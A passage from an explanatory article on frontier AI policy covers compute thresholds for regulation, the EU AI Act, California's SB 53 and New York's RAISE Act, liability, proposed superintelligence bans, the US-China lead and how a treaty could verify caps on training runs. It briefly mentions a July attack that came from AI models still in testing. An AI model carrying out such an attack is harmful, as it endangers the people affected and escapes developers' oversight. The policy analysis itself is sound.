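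Amodei replies that the rules he supports would fall entirely or mostly on frontier companies. That depends on how a law defines the frontier. Most laws use the number of calculations in a training run. According to HotAir, sample legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress set the threshold at 10²⁵ calculations, while current frontier models use about 10²⁷. The rules would then also cover companies that train with a hundredth as much computation. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. If HotAir's account is accurate, the critics have a good point about the draft, but Congress could address it by raising the threshold or exempting companies with little revenue.

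The objection is stronger for some rules than for others. Audits have fixed costs, so they do favour large companies. The waiting period would help smaller companies, because it applies only to a model that advances the frontier. A start-up a year behind wouldn't have to wait, and it could catch up while the leader did.

HotAir also claims that the likely auditors belong to the same social circle as Anthropic's founders, but it offers gossip rather than evidence of bias, and METR takes no payment for its assessments. Still, few organisations have the expertise to examine a frontier model, and a small group of specialists who know one another may well share blind spots. Licensing several evaluators and giving the government one of its own would reduce that risk and make it harder for a company to choose who assesses it.

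### What the laws already require

Frontier developers already have legal duties, most of them about assessing and disclosing danger.

| Law | Who it covers | What it requires | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models presumed to pose systemic risk, normally above 10²⁵ calculations | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
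| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations, with the main duties on those with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, also above 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

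Illinois has passed its own law for frontier developers, SB 315. The industry wants Congress to replace state rules with a single federal law, partly because those rules are multiplying.

The European Act is the strongest of the three in the table, because the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. But it applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, and the July attack came from models in testing. The three laws can make dangers more visible and bind all the developers in their territory, but none of them limits how fast a company can develop AI if it tests and reports properly.

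The American fines are tiny compared with what the companies stand to gain. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would bring in the amount of New York's $3 million fine in about 24 minutes. The European fine is a percentage of past revenue, so it lags behind a company that grows this quickly. Three per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue is $138 million, which it earned in about 18 hours that quarter. The power to withdraw a model is a much greater threat than the fine.

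Mowshowitz concludes that a company can submit one document to comply with a disclosure law and work from another. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He also doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game, so he wants outsiders to audit these reports.

### Liability

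Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. Under ordinary American negligence law, a victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Under a revised European directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, a person harmed by a defective product can claim without proving negligence. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product.

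Amodei wants regulation in addition to existing liability. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that a company that obeys the AI rules should still be liable if it fails to take reasonable care. This safeguard matters because a law that protected any company that completed a checklist would remove the incentive to look for dangers the checklist had missed.

Liability fails for the largest disasters because the damages could exceed what any company can pay. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a much larger risk. Suppose an AI causes $10 million of damage but had one chance in 1,000 of causing $1 trillion. The expected cost of the larger disaster is $1 billion, and a court could add roughly that much to the damages. Companies would then have a reason to avoid near misses while they are still solvent.

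American courts would probably resist such an award. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional, and this award would be a hundred times the ordinary damages. Judges would also need a credible estimate of the larger risk. Legislators could get part of the same effect by requiring developers to buy insurance, since insurers would want to inspect the models and charge careless companies more.

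### Banning superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it. Its signatories include Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist.

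Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Common Dreams reports that the bill would ban superintelligence permanently, which is stricter than the Statement, and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive regulations.

If everyone obeyed a ban on superintelligence, no company would need to fear that a rival would build it. But nobody can test whether a model is superintelligent before someone has built it, so a workable ban has to stop developers earlier, at a level they can measure. Legislators would then face the same arguments about computing power, perplexity and capability tests as the advocates of pacing. Terminology may also cause confusion. Trump has ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and a ban on "superintelligence"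 in that sense would cover ordinary AI such as spam filters.

Amodei rejects a full pause because he thinks that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. His answer would show how much of the disagreement is about China and how much is about the danger itself.

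### Would China go ahead?

American rules don't bind Chinese companies. If China were about to overtake the United States, an American slowdown could let less careful or more hostile developers reach superintelligence first. The size of that risk depends on how far ahead the United States is.

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Amodei similarly says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. HotAir gives a smaller gap, citing an index on which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra only two months earlier. But that is a single index, and OpenAI released a better model two weeks later.

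Suppose American companies have a seven-month lead and drop to half speed while Chinese companies keep their pace. The lead would shrink by half a month every month and last 14 months. At three-quarters speed, it would last 28 months. These estimates may be too pessimistic, because Chinese developers partly learn from American models and might slow down too if they had less to copy. Either way, a seven-month lead is long enough for Anthropic's six-week delay or a waiting period of a few months, but not for a pause of several years that China doesn't share.

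Amodei would protect the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests and doubts that Chinese companies would push the frontier very far on their own. Even if both are right about the next year, they could be wrong about the next five, because export controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips.

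Chinese officials have sent mixed signals. HotAir reports that China's AI safety framework warns of AI that speeds up its own improvement, the danger that worries Amodei. But when he called in September for a slowdown, a foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's plan included both cooperation with China and tighter controls on its chips, so the reaction doesn't show that China would refuse a more balanced offer.

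The American and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump met Xi in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Axios reports in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two sides also agreed to hold regular talks. A hotline could keep an accident from turning into a military crisis, but neither government has accepted a limit on development.

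For a limit to work, each country would have to be able to check on the other. The largest training runs are fairly easy to detect. A run of 10²⁷ calculations over three months would need about 320,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed. The chips and their cooling would draw around 450 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized power station produces. Satellites and electricity records could reveal such a site. Newer chips would reduce the number needed, but the site would still not be easy to hide. A smaller run of 10²⁵ calculations would need only about 3,200 H100s, which could fit in an ordinary data centre.

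Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of it to see whether the snapshots matched. This would let them check for forbidden runs without taking a copy of every model, but both countries would have to trust the hardware and know where most of the chips were.

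A waiting period would be much harder to verify than a cap on training runs. Satellites cannot detect a company secretly using a new model to improve the next one, so inspectors would need to work inside Chinese and American laboratories, which both governments treat as strategic assets. A cap on the largest runs is therefore more realistic for a first treaty, although it would become harder to enforce as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips.
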